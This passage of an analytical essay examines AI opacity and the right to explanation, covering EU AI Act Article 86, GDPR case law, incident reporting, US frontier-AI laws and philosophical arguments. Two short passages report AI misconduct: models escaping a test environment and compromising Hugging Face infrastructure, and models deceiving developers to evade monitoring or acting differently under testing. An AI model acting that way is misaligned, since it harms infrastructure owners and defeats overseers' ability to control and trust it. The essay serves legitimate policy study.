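The right's supporters mostly defend it by pointing to what people can do with an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers who don't know the reasons can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, and that deployers then escape adequate scrutiny. The Sozialministerium, Austria's social affairs ministry, similarly says in its manual for businesses, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), that people often need an explanation before they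 can claim compensation or go to court. Both arguments treat opacity as a risk factor, even though the law addresses it with a right. They leave open the moral question of whether people are owed reasons even when they could do nothing with them.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, because the Omnibus did not change its starting date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant could argue that the article already covers their case because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list exists. The lender could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. The lender's reading seems stronger, but the Omnibus doesn't resolve the point.

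Even after that date, many applicants may have no claim under the Act. For high-risk systems already on the market before then, the Act will apply to operators only if someone significantly changes the system's design. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. A private lender could therefore keep using an old, opaque system for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

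Penalties for breaching Article 86 are less certain than those for the other articles. The provisions that carry the €15 million ceiling include Article 50 and the main duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 86. Member states must set penalties for other infringements themselves.

### What a company must explain

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, has therefore published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system's output.

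The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what the GDPR right requires (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute over its answer went through the Austrian authorities and courts before reaching the EU court.

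The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

For the lender, this could mean telling an applicant that the model would have approved her loan without the unpaid debt on her file. If she has repaid the debt, she can see the mistake. The lender's analysts can produce such an answer even for a neural network they can't interpret, by running it again with the debt removed. So the lender can meet the Court's standard, at least for single decisions, without making the whole model interpretable. The standard is less useful for finding faults that show up only across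 many applicants, such as a tendency to refuse people from one district. The requirement to explain what the agency actually applied also excludes the plausible but false explanations that Gipiškis and colleagues warn about.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company may therefore be able to withhold some details from the applicant but not from the authority or court, which resembles de Laat's proposal to reserve full transparency for oversight bodies.

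According to the Court, the right exists mainly to let people state their view and contest the decision. That reason is based on consequences, but the right doesn't depend on them, so a company infringes it even by refusing to explain a decision that the person could never have overturned.

But in an earlier case, *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court held that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also show that she suffered damage, although it need not be financial or reach any minimum level of seriousness. Withholding an explanation therefore always interferes with a person's right under EU data protection law, but she can be compensated only if it also causes her damage.

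The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more specific protection. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, she can ask for human intervention, including an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. If the hypothetical lender makes consumer loans in the EU and ignores such a request, it has failed in a duty to explain, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

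### Could withholding an explanation be a serious incident?

Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" to national authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act, normally within 15 days of learning of them. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious under Article 3(49) if it directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

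One could argue that withholding an explanation qualifies under the last of these. The GDPR protects the right to personal data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which specifically includes access to one's own data. A company that refuses an explanation the GDPR requires has therefore infringed an obligation that protects a fundamental right. There is also precedent for connecting opacity with fundamental rights. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the welfare-fraud system SyRI partly because people could not check how it worked. Infringing such an obligation is also the only one of the four outcomes that the Act does not limit with a word such as "serious".

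The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes the argument much harder to sustain. It says that the clause needs a narrow reading, since the reporting duty is meant only for serious incidents and authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale". The guidance gives three examples, none of which involves a missing explanation: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with certain names or from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

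If the lender ignored 3,000 requests a year, that could meet the requirement of scale, though the draft sets no figure. It is less clear whether each refusal to explain is a significant interference. Before either question arises, the infringement must result from an incident or malfunction of the AI system. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to the standard stated in the provider's technical documentation. If managers have decided not to send reasons, the system has worked as planned.

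A broken explanation tool would be different. If the provider promises in its documentation that the system can give the main reason for each refusal, but a fault makes it give thousands of applicants the wrong one, that is a malfunction that could lead the lender to infringe its duty to explain. This is probably the strongest case for calling opacity a serious incident under the draft, but it depends on an explanation being false, and a failure to give any explanation would still be hard to classify as one.

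The draft does use a mistaken refusal as an example of indirect causation, in which a credit scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and she is denied a loan. But to meet the definition, a single wrongful refusal would still have to lead to one of the four outcomes. The €1,000 loss doesn't look like serious harm to property, which the draft assesses by such things as repair costs and whether the property is still usable.

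For lenders, the only reporting clause in the AI Act that matters may be the one on fundamental rights, which the Commission wants to read narrowly. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that Article 73 would cover only fundamental-rights violations in sectors that have equivalent reporting rules of their own. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq applies this to finance, and gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of what firms would still report.

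The guidance isn't binding, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus passed. The Omnibus also left Article 73's date unchanged but postponed the classification that the article relies on, so it's uncertain when Article 73 will apply, as it is for Article 86.

The OECD uses a broader definition, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes human rights violations and breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. A lender's policy of not giving applicants reasons is arguably a circumstance in the use of a system, and it leads to a breach of the GDPR when applicants ask for them. The policy could therefore be an AI incident under this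 definition even though nothing malfunctioned.

The OECD also has a separate category of "serious" incidents, for which the breach itself must be serious, and it calls an event that could lead to harm an "AI hazard". In the loan case, the opaque model is a hazard while it only makes harm more likely, and an incident occurs once somebody loses money or the lender breaks its duty to explain. The AI Act has no reporting category for hazards. This makes sense for a duty backed by penalties, because almost any system could be called potentially harmful, but authorities may learn little about opacity from incident reports as a result.

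Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models. This duty became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

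### Risks and their sources in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The chapter separates risks from their sources more clearly than the Act does.

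artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the procedure. Developers first make an inventory of potential risks, then examine the characteristics and sources of these risks to decide which are systemic. They must also assess several risks that the Code specifies in advance. An appendix to the chapter has a separate part for each step:

| Part of the appendix | Contents | Does opacity appear? |
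|---|---|---|
| 1.1, types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | No |
| 1.2, nature of systemic risks | Features such as speed, reach and irreversibility | No |
| 1.3, sources of systemic risk | What models can do, what they tend to do, and the conditions of their release and use | Yes, as a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency |
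| 1.4, specified systemic risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No |

The list of sources includes opacity among the conditions surrounding a model, along with others such as the level of human oversight and weak security. This treats opacity almost purely as a risk factor, although a developer could in principle also count a widespread denial of explanations under the types of risk, which include risks to fundamental rights. But a systemic risk has to arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and spread at scale, which would exclude the lender's scorecard and most ordinary refusals to give reasons.

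Under this classification, a developer must estimate how likely and how severe a cyberattack using its model would be, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to make a separate estimate for opacity, but it must consider whether the difficulty of understanding the model makes a cyberattack, or one of the other risks, more likely or harder to prevent.

Opacity also affects how far anyone can rely on these estimates, as NIST said of inscrutability. Under the Code, developers must add safety margins to their criteria for acceptable risk. The margins must allow for capabilities that emerge after an assessment, mitigations that someone may circumvent, and the limits of the assessment itself, such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do. A developer that understands its model poorly should therefore leave a wider margin. After release, according to the same overview,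 developers must keep tracking "opaque model characteristics" that bear on systemic risk.

A different chapter of the Code deals with missing information. Signatories must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years, give it to the AI Office on request, and normally respond within 14 days when companies that build on the model request information. This makes transparency a mitigation, and failing to provide it may be an oversight failure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties, including by demanding information or access to a model.

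### California and New York

American state laws on the most advanced models focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

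The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Even without such an incident or a near miss, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or departs from its own framework.

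California's SB 53 can treat non-disclosure as an oversight failure and a risk factor without taking a position on whether it harms anyone. Non-disclosure is a breach because someone had a duty to disclose, which is the test for an oversight failure. The duty exists because secrecy could let a catastrophic risk go unnoticed, and this makes non-disclosure a risk factor too. Similarly, a driver can be fined for missing a vehicle inspection even if the brakes are good, because waiting for accidents would be a poor way to enforce brake safety.

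SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve physical injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. Without requiring either, one covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This covers some of the behaviour behind Rost's hardest kind of opacity, where a model acts differently because it detects that someone is testing it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would not cover a model that misled its developer without causing any of the four outcomes.

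New York's RAISE Act has become much more like SB 53 since the legislature first passed it in June 2025. The original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. The law now mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about incidents.

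The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the state does not have to prove that the missing information caused any injury.

Neither law helps the refused loan applicant, who has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law that entitles applicants to specific reasons for a refusal. SB 53 also lets developers black out published material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Neither law sets a minimum for how well developers must understand their models, so a company can meet its duty to disclose by accurately reporting that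 it can't explain much of its model's behaviour.

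## Is anyone harmed by opacity when the decision is correct?

European law can entitle the 2,800 correctly refused applicants to an explanation, but that doesn't settle whether they lose anything when they get none. A case where nothing can go wrong later helps answer that question. One of the 2,800 might be a woman whose debts were too high for her to repay the loan. The lender never tells her why it refused. She would not have appealed, doesn't want to borrow again, and forgets the application within a month. If opacity is a harm in itself, it has harmed her, and someone should be able to say what she lost.

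### Harm and wrong

Harming someone means leaving her worse off, while wronging her means breaching a duty to her. Most injuries do both, but either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the road harms his rival without wronging her. In an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a stranger naps in your bed while you are out and leaves no trace. He has wronged you, although you have lost nothing and may never find out.

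The draft European standard could count the nap as a harm, while the ISO wording would not. But the difference isn't only about words, because harms and wrongs enter into decisions differently. Suppose the lender's unseen reviewers already catch every wrongful refusal, and the lender could give reasons only by switching to a simpler model, with which 50 wrongful refusals a year would slip past them. Those 50 people would lose €50,000 between them, or about €18 for each of the 2,800 who would now get a reason. Anyone who thinks silence harms the 2,800 has to ask whether it harms them by more than €18 each. Anyone who thinks it only wrongs them may refuse to do the sum, as most people would refuse to put a price on the nap, and say that the lender must give reasons unless the cost is extreme. (Real lenders may not face this choice. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons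 to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.)

### Explanations as self-defence

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, develops at length the argument that institutions owe people reasons. She begins with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge, and with teachers in Washington, D.C., who could find nobody to explain the proprietary model behind their colleagues' dismissals. Her argument runs as follows:

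1. People have a right to something when it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, adjusting their conduct to the rules to get what they want, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes.
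3. This interest is weighty in institutions that have power over people who can't avoid them, because such institutions are fair and legitimate only if those people can look after their own interests.
4. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten that ability.
5. Explanations protect it better than bare evidence does.
6. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

This argument can apply to private lenders because Vredenburgh includes firms that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life, and she counts credit as one of those goods.

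To show why evidence isn't enough, she describes Kyle Behm, who was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs that required personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. An applicant without a lawyer in the family would probably not have known what "red" meant or why an employer might be wrong to rely on it.

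The burden on institutions stays tolerable because Vredenburgh asks for fairly modest explanations. Institutions would have to state their rules at a high level, give the reasons for them, describe what generally causes the outcomes they care about (such as repaying a loan), and provide free experts to help people use this information. The lender could do much of this by publishing its criteria and paying for an advice line. Vredenburgh would want more personal explanations where people's prospects depend heavily on credit.

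On this argument, most of the 2,800 suffer later losses, such as a missed chance to pay off a debt and reapply. The woman who has forgotten her application would not have used an explanation, so she lacked only the ability to defend her interests. It is hard to say whether that leaves her worse off. Suppose a clerk locks away her passport during a year in which she never thinks of travelling. Some people would call that a loss, because having options is part of being in control of one's life. Buijsman describes a similar view of explanations, on which it matters whether people could have steered an outcome themselves, even if the outcome would have been the same.

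This is the best argument for calling opacity a harm in itself. By this argument, a single unexplained refusal is a very small harm, but someone who gets no reasons from her bank, her employer or the benefits office has lost control over a good part of her life.

Vredenburgh's claim about fairness supports a different conclusion. If an unavoidable institution is unfair unless people can defend themselves in it, the lender treated the woman unfairly whether or not she had anything to defend. Like a guilty defendant convicted without a lawyer, she has been wronged even if she can't show a loss.

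### Due process, dignity and public power

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from the American constitutional rule that government may not take away a person's liberty or property without notice and a chance to be heard. A notice without reasons gives the person nothing to answer, so an agency that can't explain its software denies them a real hearing. Citron also objects that programmers who turn policy into code can change the policy in ways that no legislature or public consultation has approved.

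American courts usually decide how much process a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Under this test, there would be little reason to explain decisions if they were all certain to be correct. In practice, nobody knows in advance which ones are. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applicants, 200 of them by mistake. It can't tell which 200, so it can only give them reasons by giving reasons to all 3,000. This is a good justification for explaining correct decisions, but it depends on what the 200 wrongly refused applicants lose.

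Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) calls this kind of concern instrumental and distinguishes it from two others. The justificatory concern is that decisions about people should rest on reasons that society accepts. The dignitary concern is that an institution treats a person as an object when it sorts her by her data without explaining itself or hearing her side. This concern applies even when the decision is correct. Buijsman links it to work by Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who think that a just procedure must let people be heard even when this isn't necessary for reaching the right result.

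It is less clear that dignity requires an explanation. Sending the woman a form letter written by the same system may treat her as much like an object as telling her nothing would. A ten-minute conversation with a loan officer might treat her better, even if the officer can't say much about the model. If she feels humiliated, that is an ordinary harm, but otherwise it is hard to identify anything she has lost. The dignity argument therefore shows at most that she was wronged, not that she was harmed. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), which discusses opaque AI in courtrooms, ties explanation rights to the values of contestation. This gives explanations a definite purpose but is less help to someone who has nothing to contest.

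Seth Lazar argues, in Buijsman's summary, that AI systems create and intensify power relations. This power must meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority if people are to keep their liberty, equal standing and collective self-government. Without explanations, people can't tell whether it meets those standards, or challenge it if it doesn't. Good results don't make up for this, just as prosperity under a kind and competent king doesn't give his subjects self-government.

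A tax office or welfare agency clearly has this kind of power. One lender among twenty probably doesn't, but a credit agency might if all twenty rely on its scores. Where the argument applies, the institution wrongs citizens in general, and it could correct this by publishing its rules and opening its records to independent critics, without writing to the woman.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people in such cases need a justification, meaning good reasons for the decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. They imagine a simple, fully transparent system for allocating donor organs that marks down patients who drive red sports cars. Nobody should trust that system, even though it is easy to understand. People do trust paracetamol, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. On this view, the lender could justify refusing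 heavily indebted applicants even if it couldn't trace how its network reached each refusal. But the network may have relied on something else, in which case the lender would be defending a rule that its model doesn't follow. Babic and colleagues therefore require reliability as well, and the 2,800 correct refusals meet that condition.

### Three objections

People put up with many unexplained decisions from other people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics hold algorithms to a standard that no human meets. Much of what influences a loan officer is unconscious, and they quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant does better with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. If asked, the officer can sincerely give some other reason. Unexplained algorithms bother people more, which the psychologist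 Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to think they understand human decisions better than they do (reported in Young, 2022).

This objection is less serious than it seems. Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation. They object to demands for a system's inner workings, and would accept the short, selective reasons that a judge or an official gives. They even grant that knowing the reasons for a decision can be a democratic value in its own right. Vredenburgh applies her argument to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, so a human loan officer who refused 2,800 people without giving reasons would owe them the same explanation.

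Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, instead defends a higher standard for machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, do so for two kinds of situation. Hill thinks human opacity is tolerable because people's hidden mental processes are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. Those in an AI system may contain new forms of discrimination or, if some researchers are right, lead to decisions that destroy humanity. This is a reasonable answer to Zerilli and colleagues, but it objects to opacity for what it might conceal, so it doesn't show that opacity harms the woman who was correctly refused.

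A second objection is that many people never want reasons. The research firm BritainThinks ran a month of online discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, which 32 members of the British public completed. According to its report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), participants didn't expect to look at information about an algorithm unless they had a problem with it. They still wanted all of it to be available, and expected journalists and researchers to read it on their behalf. One woman over 65 said she wouldn't be particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but that people should be able to look, especially if they felt unfairly treated. The group was small and chosen for variety, not to be representative, so the study can't show how many refused borrowers would ask for reasons.

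People can have a right to reasons even if they are indifferent to them. Many people never ask for their medical records, but a hospital would still wrong them by denying them access. Indifference does matter to whether they are harmed, though. Few of the 2,800 may be harmed if the harm is not receiving reasons, but all of them are if the harm is being unable to get them. The participants mostly wanted access in case something went wrong, which suggests that they valued it as a safeguard.

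An explanation can also be accurate but useless. Vredenburgh cites Indiana's partly automated welfare system, which sent people refusals marked "failure to cooperate". The phrase could mean a missing document or an unsigned form, and people no longer had a caseworker to ask. Ankolekar (2026) writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that patients face similar barriers, because even a well-meant explanation may not reach them in a form they can use. *An Uninterpretable Right* traces the problem to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning, and calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading.

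Some explanations may not even be accurate. Babic and colleagues describe a tool called LIME, whose explanations they call rationalisations. It explains a refusal by building a much simpler model that would also have refused the same applicant, then reporting what counted in the simple model. Another applicant would get a different simple model, because each one approximates the original only for similar cases.

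Vredenburgh's answer to unclear explanations is to supply free experts. One could add that an applicant who can't understand the letter still faces an opaque decision, so the Indiana notices didn't remove opacity and can't show whether removing it is valuable. A better test is an explanation that is true and clear but gives the person nothing to do. For example, the lender might tell the woman that it refused her because of a bankruptcy two years ago. She can't change that and has no reason to dispute it, but many people in her place would still want to know that the reason was the bankruptcy and not their surname. If she is better off for knowing, opacity can be a harm in itself, but the benefit of the explanation is modest, and someone who doesn't care about the reason doesn't seem to get it.

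Others conclude that such considerations can't support a general right to an explanation. Cordasco and Véliz argue that reasons help people defend themselves only if the reasons are true and can be checked, and that demanding such reasons makes decisions worse when the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way. This might apply to choosing between unusual business ideas, but not to using a scorecard with fixed criteria. They think legality, fairness and trust can still justify a duty to explain in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*. They find that, for the most popular versions of the right, an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way than others to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases, which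 involve wrong decisions rather than correct ones, too rare to support a right.

### Missing information in American courts

American federal courts face a similar question when someone sues over missing information, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury to have "standing". In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters were injured because they could not obtain information that, on their reading, the law required AIPAC to make public. But the voters also had a use for the information, since the Court noted that it would help them judge candidates for office.

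*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) supports the opposite view. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as potential terrorists or drug traffickers but sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to third parties, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate label. Nobody outside the company had seen the false label in the other 6,332 people's files.

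The class had also complained that TransUnion told them about the label in a separate letter, without the summary of rights that the law requires. Nobody except Sergio Ramirez could show that this had made any difference to them, and the Court held that an informational injury with no adverse effects doesn't give standing. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) notes that the ruling also limited Congress's power to decide what counts as an injury. In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, Citron and Daniel Solove criticize the underlying doctrine because it lets courts turn away people whom Congress has expressly allowed to sue.

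The Court distinguished *Akins* rather than overruling it. It reasoned that TransUnion's customers had received the information, only in the wrong format, and that *Akins* involved a law that entitles the whole public to information. A lender that gives no reasons falls between the two cases, since it withholds the information entirely but owes it to only one person.

Lower courts have disagreed about people much like the 2,800. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), a Philadelphia transit agency turned down job applicants because of their criminal records without first showing them their background reports. The applicants didn't claim that the reports were wrong. The Third Circuit let them sue anyway, because Congress had meant people to see such reports and have a chance to respond. The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result that year in *Dutta v. State Farm*, where nothing the applicant could have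 said would have changed the decision.

Rulings since *TransUnion* have not settled the matter. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), the Third Circuit allowed renters to sue over screening reports that did not name their sources, but said that plaintiffs must show adverse effects from the omission. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), a disabled woman had sued hotels for missing accessibility information although she had no plans to stay there. The Supreme Court could have used the case to clarify the rule, but dismissed it as moot.

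Standing only determines who can sue in federal court, so a person without it may still have suffered a wrong. Due process cases are closer to the moral question, though due process binds governments and not private lenders. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a school district used scores from a company's secret software in deciding which teachers to dismiss. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. They didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, but the judge worried that a teacher could lose her job because of a typing mistake or faulty code without anyone noticing. He suggested that the district could stop using the scores without the company having to reveal its secrets. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

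Eric Loomis had less success in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the COMPAS case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, even though he couldn't see how the tool weighed them. It also noted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court was satisfied that the score alone had not decided the sentence, whereas in Houston the secret number could decide the outcome by itself.

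An older case, *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), deals most directly with correct decisions. Schools in Chicago had suspended pupils without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held that if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself caused them injury, such as distress. They were entitled to the dollar because the right to a hearing doesn't depend on whether the person would have won. If the woman's lender were a government agency with the same duty, she would be in much the same position, with a valid complaint but no loss that needs compensation.

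### How far the argument reaches

These arguments are strongest when an institution makes a serious decision about an identifiable person who couldn't easily avoid it. Vredenburgh doesn't extend the right she defends to low-stakes decisions, and she demands less of a system that hands out benefits than of one that imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to. When a high-stakes decision imposes such harms or withholds such entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

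It is unclear how much of this applies to a general-purpose model whose workings nobody understands. The arguments from self-advocacy and dignity apply only where there is a decision, a person it concerns, and someone who owes her reasons. A model that drafts emails makes no such decision. If the lender uses the same model to refuse loans, the duty to explain is the lender's and concerns the refusal. Buijsman argues that people must be able to explain the decision itself, which they can sometimes do while an opaque model assists them. For instance, a model could pull figures from an applicant's payslips, and a loan officer could then decide on grounds she can state. He thinks institutions should avoid arrangements in which the model effectively decides and a human only checks its output.

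Lazar's argument might also apply when millions of people rely on one model for information. Its developer may then have power over what they learn, and they may be entitled to know how the developer uses it. Whether this amounts to governing them is debatable, since they can often switch to a competitor. A developer that doesn't understand its own model also has no explanation to disclose, so the complaint must be that it released the model, and that complaint usually depends on what the model might do. The problems that Wood and Rebera list for opaque systems, including unpredictable behaviour and weaker human control, all concern what such systems might do.

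## Does opacity make other harms more likely?

The loan example assumes that giving reasons would reverse half of the wrongful refusals. For real systems, the effect of giving reasons has to be measured, and it depends on who lacks information and what they would do if they had it.

### Four mechanisms

**Errors go undetected.** A model can learn a faulty rule from its training data and produce wrong outputs. These look like any other outputs, so staff have no reason to investigate, and if they do, they can't trace the outputs back to the rule. The fault remains and losses accumulate. Lenders are especially exposed. A lender soon learns when a borrower it accepted defaults, but if it wrongly refuses an applicant, its records contain no sign of the mistake because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

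Partial understanding can also hide a fault. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes two analyses of American mortgage data that used Shapley values, a way of dividing a model's prediction among the facts that went into it. In 2023 Agarwal and colleagues found that a random forest was fairer than a logistic regression, a simpler model. In 2025 Babaei and colleagues looked at large loans separately and found both models unfair there. The random forest seemed fair across all loans together, so an auditor who saw only the overall figures would have passed it.

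**People can't contest decisions.** Applicants know things about themselves that a lender doesn't, so they can find mistakes that its staff miss. To get a mistake corrected, an applicant must learn what the decision was based on, notice the error, prove it, and reach someone who can change the result. Opacity prevents the first step. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers review their credit reports. About a fifth of them disputed something and got at least one report changed, and about 5% of all participants moved into a better credit tier as a result. The study had no comparison group, but few people could have disputed an entry they had never seen.

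**Users trust the system too much or too little.** Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's 3,000 refusals, 200 of them wrongful, but can't see the reasons for any. If she trusts the model completely, all 200 wrongful refusals stand. If she distrusts it and overturns one refusal in ten at random, she corrects about 20 wrongful refusals but also approves about 280 people whom the model was right to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes the same two errors among doctors, who may follow bad advice because a system seems authoritative or ignore good advice because they distrust algorithms. Explanations can make the first error worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads users to trust wrong advice.

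**Testers can't predict how an opaque system will behave in new conditions.** Testers can try only a sample of the situations a system will meet. If they know the rule it follows, they can work out what it will do in the rest. Otherwise they have to assume it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. The lender's model might have learned to treat frequent changes of employer as a sign of bad debt. That rule would work until short contracts became normal among people with sound finances.

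An unpredicted error can do more damage when nobody can catch it in time. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that mistakes an unarmed person for a threat. If the system only raises an alert, a human can check the video and see that there is no weapon. If it controls an autonomous weapon that is out of contact with its operators, it may be impossible to stop the attack. The operators also couldn't have restricted the weapon's use beforehand to avoid the mistake, because they didn't know it was possible.

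### What would show that opacity is the cause?

Opaque systems might do more damage for reasons other than their opacity. Organisations use large neural networks for hard tasks, on which any method makes mistakes, and complex systems have more parts that can fail. A hospital that found more errors among its most opaque tools than among its simplest might still not know whether opacity caused any of them.

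To find out, researchers have to keep the model and the task the same and change only what people know. The lender could send reasons to a random half of its refused applicants. Each half would include about 100 wrongful refusals. On the figures assumed so far, the lender would reverse about 50 of them in the half that got reasons and none in the other half, and only the reasons could explain the difference.

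Each mechanism needs its own version of this comparison, because each involves different people.

| Mechanism | Who lacks understanding | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | Developers and auditors | Auditors search the same faulty model with and without a view of its workings; count the faults they find |
| No way to contest | People subject to decisions | A random half of them receive true reasons; count the mistakes that get corrected |
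| Misplaced trust | Staff who use the output | Staff get the same advice with and without a view of what it rests on; score right and wrong advice separately |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Testers | Testers forecast what the system will do in new conditions, with and without a view of its workings; score the forecasts |

Most of the experiments are about misplaced trust, probably because it is easy to show people advice on a screen with or without an explanation. They can show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, but not whether opacity is a risk factor in general. If explanations help, people who get them should overrule wrong advice more often without also overruling more of the right advice.

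### Experiments with and without explanations

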